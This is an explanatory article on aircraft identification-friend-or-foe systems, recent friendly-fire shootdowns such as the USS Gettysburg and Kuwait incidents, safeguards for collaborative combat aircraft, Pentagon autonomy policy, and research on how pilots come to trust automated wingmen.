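In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot described the usual order of steps in air defence. A pilot first queries the other aircraft electronically and, if no friendly reply comes back, moves in to identify it by eye. Even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target until it shows hostile intent, and simply flying along does not count as hostile intent.

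That order suits a fighter patrolling over a friendly country. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot fly out and look, and has little time. An object travelling at 250 metres per second arrives two minutes after the radar first detects it 30 kilometres away.

### How a friend answers, and what silence means

The IFF equipment on a ship, missile battery or fighter sends a coded signal at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies at 1,090 megahertz. The time between signal and reply gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing, so software can match the reply to a radar track. At a distance of 100 kilometres, the signals' round trip takes less than a thousandth of a second.

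Airliner transponders use the same two frequencies as military ones and reply to any interrogation signal, so an ordinary reply does not show whose side an aircraft is on. Mode 5, the identification system that American and NATO forces currently use, encrypts both the interrogation and the reply. Only a transponder that holds the current key can reply correctly, and it ignores invalid interrogations, which makes it harder for an enemy to trigger a transmission.

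A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old key, or the aircraft's body may block the signal. The fault may also be on the interrogating side. IFF cannot identify an enemy, because an enemy, an airliner and a friend with a dead transponder all fail to give the coded reply.

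Suppose *F* friendly and *E* enemy aircraft are in the area, and a fraction *m* of the friendly ones show no valid reply for whatever reason. If enemies never show one, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly is

*Fm*/(*Fm* + *E*)

With 45 friendly aircraft and five enemies, the result depends heavily on how well the equipment is working.

| Friendly aircraft that show no reply | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly |
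|---|---|
| 3% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 100%, because the interrogator has failed | 90% |

In the last case, silence carries no information, so the 90% is just the share of aircraft in the sky that are friendly. A shooter who thinks the equipment is working may judge a silent aircraft to be probably hostile when it is 90% likely to be friendly. Knowing whether the interrogator works is therefore as important as knowing whether the aircraft replied.

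Position reports over a tactical data link provide a second check, since friendly aircraft send them without being asked. But the reports go out of date within seconds, and if a friendly aircraft stops sending them, its radar track may appear to belong to another aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly jets in separate incidents. One was a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, and both crew members died. The other was a US Navy jet, whose pilot died.

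New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that later inquiries found the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. The Patriot crew apparently lacked both sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

By this account, the transponder failed first, but the aircraft was lost because the battery had no good way to detect the failure. A ground battery usually cannot check an aircraft by sight, so it depends more than a fighter does on links to people with a wider view of the airspace.

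### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

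USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 was puzzling at first because ships in a battle group share radar and radio links, as Fortune (2024) noted that day. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that those links had contributed to the mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe failures at almost every step leading to the shootdown.

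The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The cruiser's crew had little reliable sensor data. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Link 16, the main American tactical data link, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and replies that did not match the tracks from the ships' shared radar network. A shift change had brought in operators who did not know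 about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's flight path did little to distinguish it from one, because an aircraft returning to a carrier flies towards the ships, as an attacking missile would. After the launch, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order the crew to cease fire for almost five minutes.

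The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" as contributing causes. "Forceful backup" roughly means crew members challenging a doubtful decision. The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available aboard, and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

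A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system its cruisers and destroyers share.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that day that the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. Jennings (2026) pointed out in *Iran conflict 2026* that neither CENTCOM nor the Kuwaiti defence ministry said which unit had fired.

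All further detail comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, citing three people familiar with initial reports. The War Zone could not independently confirm this but thought the damage to one jet fitted an attack from the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's own unnamed sources also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The former fighter pilot inferred from the crews' survival that the shooter had probably fired a small heat-seeking missile from behind.

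Neither government appears to have published a cause since then. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot received a reply, or what the rules of engagement allowed. If the press reports are right, the shooter may have been close enough to identify the aircraft by sight, and either did not try or misidentified them three times.

The threat of Iranian air attack was real, which may have made a mistake more likely. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian strike aircraft heading for an air base that week. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before the F-15Es were lost.

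New Lines Magazine used the shootdown to warn about AI in weapons, but it offered no evidence that AI had played any part.

Similar caution applies to the F-16 that the US Air Force lost on 4 December 2026. In its preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). In that statement, CENTCOM did not give the other aircraft's type or say whether it had a crew. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 before its pilot ejected. The Americans had at first suspected an Iranian missile, and the Pentagon has since decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait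 of Hormuz*).

### How friendly forces would recognise a CCA

A warship's crew can mistake an 18-metre fighter for a cruise missile, so they can also mistake a CCA for one. CCAs are much smaller than crewed fighters, and a small, fast jet without a valid IFF reply may look very like a cruise missile to a radar operator. A CCA returning from a mission would also fly towards friendly forces, as the Super Hornets did.

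Friendly radars may detect an aircraft late if it reflects little radar energy, and then lose it again. Each time the track breaks, the software may start a new one with no identity, so the crew would have to identify the same aircraft several times in one flight.

Visual checks will also be less reliable at first. Many pilots know the outline of an F-15, but few allied crews have seen an FQ-42A or an FQ-44A. Training can fix this if it reaches every air force in the area, not just the squadrons that fly with CCAs.

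A CCA also has nobody aboard to notice a mistake. The Super Hornet crews saw the missiles coming, and someone gave a voice warning, but too late. A CCA could be programmed to send an alarm when a friendly radar locks on to it, but the alarm would have to reach the people firing, who may be on a different network from the pilot directing the CCA. That pilot might only see the CCA's symbol disappear.

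A mistaken shot would also endanger any crewed aircraft nearby. A missile fired at a CCA 500 metres from an F-22 could home in on the F-22 instead.

#### Radio silence

When crews switch off their data links and transponders to hide from the enemy, friendly air defences have to rely on the airspace plan to identify their aircraft. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, late changes had left the cruiser's crew mistaken about which aircraft were still flying. A silent CCA would depend on air defence crews having that information right.

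A CCA that transmits nothing can still receive new orders and the positions of friendly aircraft. It could also stay silent except to answer valid Mode 5 interrogations, which exposes it much less than regular position reports do. The best setting probably depends on the greater danger at that point in the flight. A reply might give the jet away deep in enemy airspace, but failing to reply is more dangerous when it flies home past a dozen friendly missile batteries.

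#### Allies with different equipment

Encrypted IFF works only between forces that have compatible equipment and the same current keys, and not every ally has Link 16. A CCA and an allied fighter that shared neither would each appear to the other as an unidentified track. The Kuwaiti shootdown involved two air forces that cooperate closely and fly American-made fighters, so shared suppliers are not enough to prevent such mistakes.

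A controller who can see both networks can pass identities between them, by voice if necessary. This is slow, and it works only if the CCA's software treats the allied aircraft as unknown until the controller's message arrives. In a coalition, the rule for aircraft that do not identify themselves must therefore work for the member with the poorest equipment.

### How a CCA could avoid attacking a friend

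The simplest protection for friendly forces is software that can leave a track classified as "unknown" for as long as necessary and never proposes an unknown track as a target. This avoids the most obvious form of misidentification, in which a system that must sort every track into friend or enemy eventually classifies a friend with a broken transponder as an enemy.

The software should also check that the CCA's own IFF equipment is working. A CCA usually flies with at least one aircraft whose identity is certain, its lead fighter, and could interrogate that fighter by IFF every few seconds. If the fighter stops replying although it is plainly still there, one of the two IFF sets has failed, and the CCA should stop treating silence from other aircraft as evidence that they are not friendly until it knows which. The operators on the Gettysburg had no such warning.

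Each label also needs to show when it was assigned and what source it came from. If a crew identified a track as hostile ten minutes ago and it has since passed through a group of other aircraft, the track may now be following a different aircraft. A busy operator may remember only that the track was marked hostile, but a program can record every crossing and downgrade the label automatically.

A CCA can wait longer than a crewed fighter before firing because it has no pilot aboard. It can fly close to an unknown aircraft and identify it with its cameras, whereas a pilot who did the same would risk being shot. If the aircraft turns out to be hostile, the Air Force loses only a machine. But the CCA may have to fire first to protect a crewed fighter or a ship, and then it has as little time to identify the target as a crewed aircraft would.

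### Who may authorise fire

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. One of its purposes is to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those in crewed and remotely operated weapons.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two because they can act alone while a person watches and can stop them. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for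 every category, a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. By July 2026, a White House memorandum had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

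Borger described a practice in which an operator approves every shot. This makes a CCA a semi-autonomous weapon by these definitions, however independently it flies. But commanders could relax this policy without changing the aircraft. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire attack on their own, although their operators make the final decision.

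Permission to attack a "specific target group" needs more care when the targets are aircraft. Just Security describes an operator who selects a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. Aircraft scatter much faster. Two jets that break away in opposite directions at 250 metres per second are 15 kilometres apart after 30 seconds, and friendly fighters may by then be among them. It would be safer to tie each permission to individual tracks and cancel it when a track breaks, even if that means asking the pilot again in the middle of a fight.

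Human approval protects friends only if the person approving has better information than the machine requesting approval. The captain of the Gettysburg had full authority and still made the wrong decision. A fighter pilot who sees only a red symbol and a request to fire can add little. The pilot can do more if the display also shows the reasons for the label, such as a missing IFF reply and the time of the last visual check, or if the fighter's own radar covers the same aircraft.

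### Whether machines would identify aircraft better

The Gettysburg case supports the argument that machines could do this job better than tired people. The investigators found that the cruiser's crew had several indications that the aircraft were friendly but failed to put them together. A computer can keep a fault report on record through a shift change and compare every track with the flight schedule, each friendly jet's last known position and the state of the IFF equipment, and fatigue would not affect its performance.

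However, a computer can only compare the data it receives, and the same case shows how bad that data can be. The IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. If hundreds of CCAs ran the same identification software, a single fault could cause identification errors in all of them on the same day, whereas tired crews tend to make different mistakes at different times.

Suppose two observers must agree before anyone fires, and each wrongly labels a friend as hostile once in 100 encounters. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 encounters. But two CCAs that run the same program on the same track from the same data link will nearly always make the same error, so their agreement is little more reliable than one label alone, though it may look like confirmation on a display.

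Better software can reduce errors caused by fatigue and forgetfulness, but only separate sources of information can reduce shared errors. These sources could include a camera on the CCA, the lead fighter's radar and a controller on another network. There is little public evidence of how well CCAs would combine them.

For now, the safest use of such software is probably as a veto. It could block a shot when the evidence conflicts or the IFF equipment has failed its check, but a person would still have to approve every shot it allows. A shared data error could then cause the software to fail to block a bad shot, but could not make it fire one by itself. However, a fault could also block good shots across the whole fleet, and an enemy who learned how to cause that fault would have a strong reason to do so.

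## What pilots' trust depends on

A fighter pilot who lets a CCA fly 30 metres away, or approves its request to fire, relies on software they have no time to inspect. Most research on such decisions has been done in laboratories, but some researchers have questioned pilots and test crews about real aircraft.

### Trust and reliance

A widely used definition from research on people at work describes trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). A pilot needs very little trust in a CCA if they watch every turn it makes, ready to cancel it, but then it gives them very little help.

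Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, applied similar ideas to machines. In their account, trust depends on three kinds of information about a system:

- Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. A pilot might judge a CCA by how often it holds its patrol line.
- Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation, for instance whether the jet ranks threats much as a pilot would.
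- Purpose is what the designers built it for. A jet built to shield its lead fighter will behave differently under attack from one built to save itself.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what the pilot does. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the system completely. But other things affect reliance too. An overloaded pilot may hand a task to an autonomous jet they distrust because nobody else is free, and a pilot who trusts the jet may still do the task by hand to stay in practice. Reliance can also be partial, as when a pilot lets the jet choose its route but not its targets.

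### Too little trust and too much

Suppose a CCA patrols reliably, but its lead pilot doubts it and uses a tablet to send it a new waypoint every 20 seconds. While looking down at the tablet, the pilot misses an enemy fighter approaching from the side. The pilot's doubt is under-trust, and Lee and See call the resulting failure to use a capable system "disuse".

Over-trust leads to "misuse", which means relying on a system where it is unsuitable. A pilot who has approved ten correct identifications might approve the next at a glance, even though the display shows that the CCA's IFF equipment has failed its check. With calibrated trust, the same pilot would let the CCA patrol but look closely at the evidence for any target while the IFF was out of order.

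A small calculation shows why more trust is not always better. Suppose the CCA identifies 90% of aircraft correctly and the pilot, working alone, 80%. If the pilot follows the CCA in a randomly chosen fraction *r* of cases, the share of correct identifications is

0.9*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*)

Suppose a pilot's own judgment is right 80% of the time and a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is right more often. The pilot then does best by always following the CCA. If jamming cuts the CCA's accuracy to 60%, the pilot does better by ignoring it. The pilot's trust therefore has to fall when the CCA's accuracy falls, and a campaign to raise confidence in CCAs generally would make that harder.

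People check a reliable system less, so they are less ready when it fails. Hobbs and Li add that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust after any mistake. They cite a pilot who expected pilots to switch off an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) if it made a single mistake. Switching it off after one bad activation would probably make a squadron less safe.

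### The Auto GCAS test pilots

Lyons and colleagues studied trust in Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a real fighter. They interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base who had worked with it. The pilots first answered an online survey about their attitudes and experiences. Two to four interviewers then questioned them for 20 minutes to an hour, and the team looked for common themes in the transcripts.

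Pilots' trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. They accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre, and came neither too early nor too late. The nuisance budget quantifies this judgement. Pilots also said they trusted the system because it was reliable. Its designers meant it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record, and the test pilots had seen it work repeatedly.

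The chevrons on the head-up display also helped pilots predict what the jet would do, and so did the recovery itself, which was familiar from their training.

The chevrons may also encourage over-trust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can go, and that pilots who expect the system to always save them may fly more aggressively. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots take more risks, some of the safety benefit disappears, and the 2% of crashes that the system was not expected to prevent may become more common.

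These interviews are good evidence of what experts noticed, but they cannot show how much each factor mattered. All four factors were present in the same system, so nobody could see whether pilots would still have trusted it without the chevrons, for example. The article also doesn't report how many pilots mentioned each factor. Test pilots had an unusual advantage because they had deliberately flown at the ground and watched the software recover the jet.

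Squadron pilots rarely get that experience. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after Auto GCAS entered service. Only about 12% of them, roughly 17 pilots, had ever experienced the system taking control. The rest must have formed their opinions from other sources, such as briefings, colleagues' stories and watching the chevrons.

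### Two hundred hours in an optionally piloted aircraft

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot aboard. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted its autonomy software to a two-seat Challenger light aeroplane and collected about 200 hours of test data between 2021 and 2023. The software could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and a safety pilot aboard could disengage it with a switch. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used these tests to study how the crews' trust rose and fell.

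Their analysis separates the trust a person has, *T*, from the trust a situation requires, *θ*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The person intervenes when *T* is less than *θ*. A pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 might leave the software alone in cruise, where *θ* is perhaps 0.4, but take over on landing, where *θ* is 0.8.

| Phase of flight | Trust and the level required | What the pilot did |
|---|---|---|
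| Taxi | Steady trust, very low requirement | Sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
| Takeoff | Requirement rose with speed, vibration and workload | Held a hand over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot | Kept hands away from the switch |
| Landing | Requirement rose fastest and reached its highest level | Held a hand over the switch again |

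The crew's behaviour changed mostly with the risk, even when the software performed just as well. Physical sensations also affected them. If the nose dropped suddenly just after takeoff, the pilot became tense and trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. In tests that rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying it themselves, although they knew the software had finer control.

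The taxi example shows why reliance is a poor measure of trust. The pilot took over out of impatience, not fear. Wang and colleagues count this as a rise in the trust required, which fits their model but stretches the meaning of trust rather far.

Only two pilots and three engineers took part, and most of the paper's authors work for Ribbit. The participants reconstructed trust only after the flights, using cockpit video and flight data, including how often the pilot had disengaged the software and where the pilot's hands were. This makes part of the result circular, because someone who infers low trust from a disengagement will find that disengagements happen when trust is low. The hand positions are firmer evidence, since the cockpit camera recorded them.

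If the same pattern holds for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), a pilot may take control of one more often in close formation without trusting it any less. Flying the CCA further away would then reduce these interventions more than trying to persuade the pilot to trust it.

### From a two-second recovery to an hour-long mission

Auto GCAS acts for only a few seconds and only to avoid hitting the ground, which the pilot always wants. A CCA may make tactical choices for an hour, and good pilots can disagree about many of them. Each factor the test pilots named has an equivalent in a CCA, but some are much harder to provide.

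| What raised trust in Auto GCAS | Nearest equivalent in a CCA |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Few needless messages, requests and changes of position |
| High reliability at one task | Sound choices across many tasks, some without an agreed right answer |
| Chevrons that show a takeover approaching | A display of where the jet is going and what it will do next |
| A familiar recovery | Tactics the pilot knows, although the best ones may be unfamiliar |

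Suppose a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) makes one tactical choice every 30 seconds, or 120 in an hour. If each choice has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of an hour without a mistake is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. A pilot who stopped relying on the jet after one error would therefore do so on most flights of an hour or more. Pilots will need to know which errors are harmless, such as a wasteful turn, and which should end their reliance on the jet, such as leaving its assigned altitude block.

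Researchers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at operational bases to read short descriptions of Auto ACAS, the air-to-air collision avoidance system, and of an autonomous wingman, then name the biggest barrier to trusting each one. For Auto ACAS, the pilots mostly worried about reliability and interference with their flying, much as the Auto GCAS test pilots had. For the wingman, their top concern was extra workload. They also worried about its reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker in the cockpit, and some feared that it would run into them. F-22 pilots doubted that it could adapt to new situations.

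So the worries about performance seem to carry over, and these pilots also had doubts about the machine's judgement. However, they were imagining an aircraft from a written description. Pilots who have flown with a CCA for several months may well have different worries.

A pilot will also have to judge several CCAs at once. In a simulation reported in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, one unreliable drone increased fighter pilots' workload but did not reduce their trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, who also led the Auto GCAS study, cautioned that this single study needed repeating. Continuing to trust the other drones is sensible if the unreliable one has a broken sensor. But if four CCAs run the same mission software and a programming fault causes one to make a bad decision, the pilot should trust all four less.

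### Training together

Military officers usually say that trust will come from practice. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the panel recorded by AFA that it takes repeated "sets and reps", not a single event. The Air Force is therefore involving pilots during development, so that they can start building trust before the jets enter service. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank, recommended this in a 2022 paper (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). She argued that CCAs' success in combat would depend more on how well they team with people than on their weapons and sensors.

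In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, compared a CCA's preparation to a pilot's wings badge. Other pilots know from the badge that its wearer has passed a standard course and will behave predictably. He thinks simulation should be part of the training, since a CCA may fly dozens or hundreds of miles from its lead, but he thinks pilots also need some live flights with it.

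The comparison with a human wingman works only while the software stays the same. If vendors send the overnight corrections that Jensen hopes for, a CCA might behave slightly differently the next day, and the lead pilot's hundred practice flights would be evidence about an earlier version. After each update, someone would have to tell pilots which behaviour had changed and perhaps give them a short flight to see it.

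Familiarity can also raise trust without any improvement in the system. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) found that people's trust in an automated car in driving simulators grew steadily during their first encounters with it, and that a malfunction lowered their trust only temporarily. Regaining trust may be reasonable after an isolated fault, but it is dangerous if the cause is still there.

Pilots also learn little about rare faults from routine practice. If a fault appears independently in one patrol out of 1,000, a pilot who has flown 100 patrols has about a 90% chance of never having seen it. Helfrich described pilots who wanted less information after watching a CCA do a task hundreds of times in simulation. They had good reason to trust it in the conditions the simulator reproduced, but they knew much less about how it would behave with a damaged sensor or a jammed link, unless the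 trainers had included those too.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether familiarity with an AI teammate improves results. Sixty people, mostly regular video game players, each flew one aircraft in a computer game while rule-based software flew another. Each pair searched for targets and identified the targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of those weapons. Beforehand, 20 people read a six-page description of the software, 20 flew a training round with it and 20 received only basic instructions.

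| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,275 | 236 |
| Six-page description | 1,287 | 140 |
| Training round | 1,295 | 253 |

The scores were almost the same, but the players behaved differently. Both prepared groups were more willing to send the software's aircraft into danger, which made sense because that aircraft could withstand more damage. Players who had trained with the software used its fully automatic mode more, while those who had read about it gave it more direct commands. Seven players sent so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and several of them took heavy damage or failed a round.

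Preparation changed how people relied on the software but did not raise their average score. Some players who had read the description delegated all the risk, which reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and a four-minute game is very different from air combat. Still, officers should not treat a pilot's growing willingness to delegate as proof that the team is fighting better.

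Good training would show pilots failures as well as successes. Some of the operational pilots interviewed about Auto ACAS later saw a video of it handling a close, high-speed pass, and their trust rose almost immediately. But one success is little evidence of how often a system works, and the 2003 flight tests had mixed results.

### What explanations can do

Explanations might help pilots match their trust to the jet's abilities. In the game that Bowers and colleagues ran, 23 players said it was useful to know how the software chose its path and targets, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. But most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use while playing. Some who had read the description needed one or two rounds before they could apply it.

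People who already do the job may be best placed to judge an explanation. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had British air traffic controllers comment aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk followed rules and chose one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculated complete plans for several aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to a decision and also drew Falcon's plans.

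This helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a threat because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed, it takes five minutes to gain one nautical mile, so the controllers considered the danger negligible. They also saw Hawk keep steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have released to its own navigation. Falcon's display contained more information, but the controllers found it harder to interpret.

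The controllers' trust depended on whether the programs worked to professional standards, and they grew more negative as the programs repeated mistakes. A clear explanation of a poor decision should lower trust, so designers cannot judge an explanation by whether people like the system more afterwards. These findings are preliminary, but the controllers' task resembles directing CCAs more than driving does, because they had to judge several aircraft whose paths might conflict.

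Even accurate feedback may not change trust quickly enough. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct four simulated CCAs from an F-16 cockpit. A tablet showed a confidence score for whether each of five radar sources was a real target or a decoy. Participants could open the separate sensor readings behind the score, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

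On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.82 in missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in those that began with bad advice, whether or not the quality later changed. Trust did not change significantly when the advice improved or worsened partway through a mission. Participants therefore tended to trust bad advice too much when it followed good advice, and good advice too little when it followed bad.

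That result is worrying for a combat aircraft whose sensors an enemy may start jamming halfway through a mission, but it needs confirming. According to the paper, the advice changed only for the last two of the five radar sources, which left little time for trust to adjust, and the analysis compared averages for whole missions. The paper is also inconsistent about which of two missions contained the change. A display that warned pilots when the CCA's accuracy had probably dropped might work better than leaving them to notice it from the results, though this experiment did not test one.

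Crews have more time for detailed explanations after a flight. Jensen told the AFA panel that software engineers had been searching through code to explain what the mission autonomy had done, which would be far too slow for a pilots' debrief. Like McMullen, he wants crews to be able to question the software, and he would have them ask a large language model why a CCA acted as it did at a particular moment. In a human debrief, instructors keep asking why until they can tell whether the pilot misperceived the situation, made a bad decision or carried out a good decision badly. The pilots interviewed for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human-AI teaming* wanted to understand a machine teammate's reasoning after it had done something wrong, but doubted they could.

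A language model could make the debriefing software's answers easier to follow, but it would need records of what the CCA detected, which options it compared and which command it sent. With those records, it could explain, for instance, that the CCA had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and engineers could check the explanation by replaying the data. If a trained neural network chose the tactics, the records might show its inputs and commands but not why it issued those commands. The software should then report that the reason is unknown.

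## Measuring a pilot's trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't measure it directly. They estimate it from what pilots say about a machine, what pilots do with it, and how pilots' bodies react while it operates. These measures often conflict. For example, a pilot may sincerely report trusting an aircraft but still watch every turn it makes.

### What pilots say

Most studies use questionnaires. Some measure a person's general readiness to trust machines, while others measure how much the person trusted one machine on one occasion. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave US Army aviators both kinds, with six statements about automation before the trials and a 12-item checklist about trust and distrust after each one.

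With a questionnaire, researchers can at least ask pilots about trust directly. But a score given after landing is one number for a whole flight, during which trust may have collapsed and recovered. Pilots may also give the answer they think their commanders want. And "I trust this aircraft" could refer to holding a patrol line or picking a target, and a pilot may trust it with one but not the other. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes a survey written specifically for AI weapons, part of a Pentagon effort on calibrated trust that began in 2023. The researchers collected data from more than 80 soldiers in settings including table-top exercises, mock battles and simulators.

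Researchers can also ask about the machine's behaviour rather than the pilot's feelings. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness*, six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School judged how appropriately a software agent behaved in dogfights while a human pilot flew as the agent directed. Their ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent, so a rating can change because the fight got harder, even if the software is the same.

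In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested a rating that people directing search-and-rescue drones entered repeatedly during a mission, to track changes in trust as they happened. Each entry takes a little attention from the task, and repeatedly thinking about whether they trust a machine may also lead people to watch it more closely.

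### What pilots do

Behaviour is harder to fake, and a computer can record it without interrupting anyone. Ranes and colleagues note that an earlier review rated behavioural measures best for aeromedical flying. But every behaviour has explanations other than trust, such as the impatience Wang and colleagues saw during taxiing.

| What the pilot does | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
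|---|---|---|
| Hands a task to the machine unprompted | Trust | The task is tedious, or nobody else is free |
| Accepts the machine's suggestion | Trust | There is no time to think of an alternative |
| Leaves the machine in control | Trust | The pilot has not noticed its mistake |
| Takes over | Distrust | Impatience, or a wish to stay in practice |
| Seldom looks at what the machine is doing | Trust | Another task has absorbed the pilot |

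### What bodies show

Sensors can track a pilot's heart rate, sweat and pupil size throughout a flight. The pilot doesn't have to do anything and can't easily control the readings. But heart rate also rises in a hard turn, whoever is flying. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart and eye data but left them out of their analysis of trust because they consider such signals closer to a measure of stress.

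Using mental workload, roughly the share of a person's attention that a task takes, to measure trust has a similar problem. A pilot who trusts the software should have more attention to spare, but the dogfight itself may also affect workload. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to find which features of a dogfight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, raise workload while software flies. If workload jumps because the opponent gets closer, an analyst who ignores the aircraft's positions may mistake the jump for distrust.

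### Comparing trust with the machine's performance

To judge whether a pilot trusts the machine too much, researchers need to know how well the machine performs and how well the pilot would do without it, however accurately they measure trust.

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the software company SoarTech, Taylor (2022) describes a pilot's trust using three probabilities. *P*_auto is the chance that the machine will succeed at a task, *P*_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed alone, and *P*_trust is the pilot's estimate of *P*_auto.

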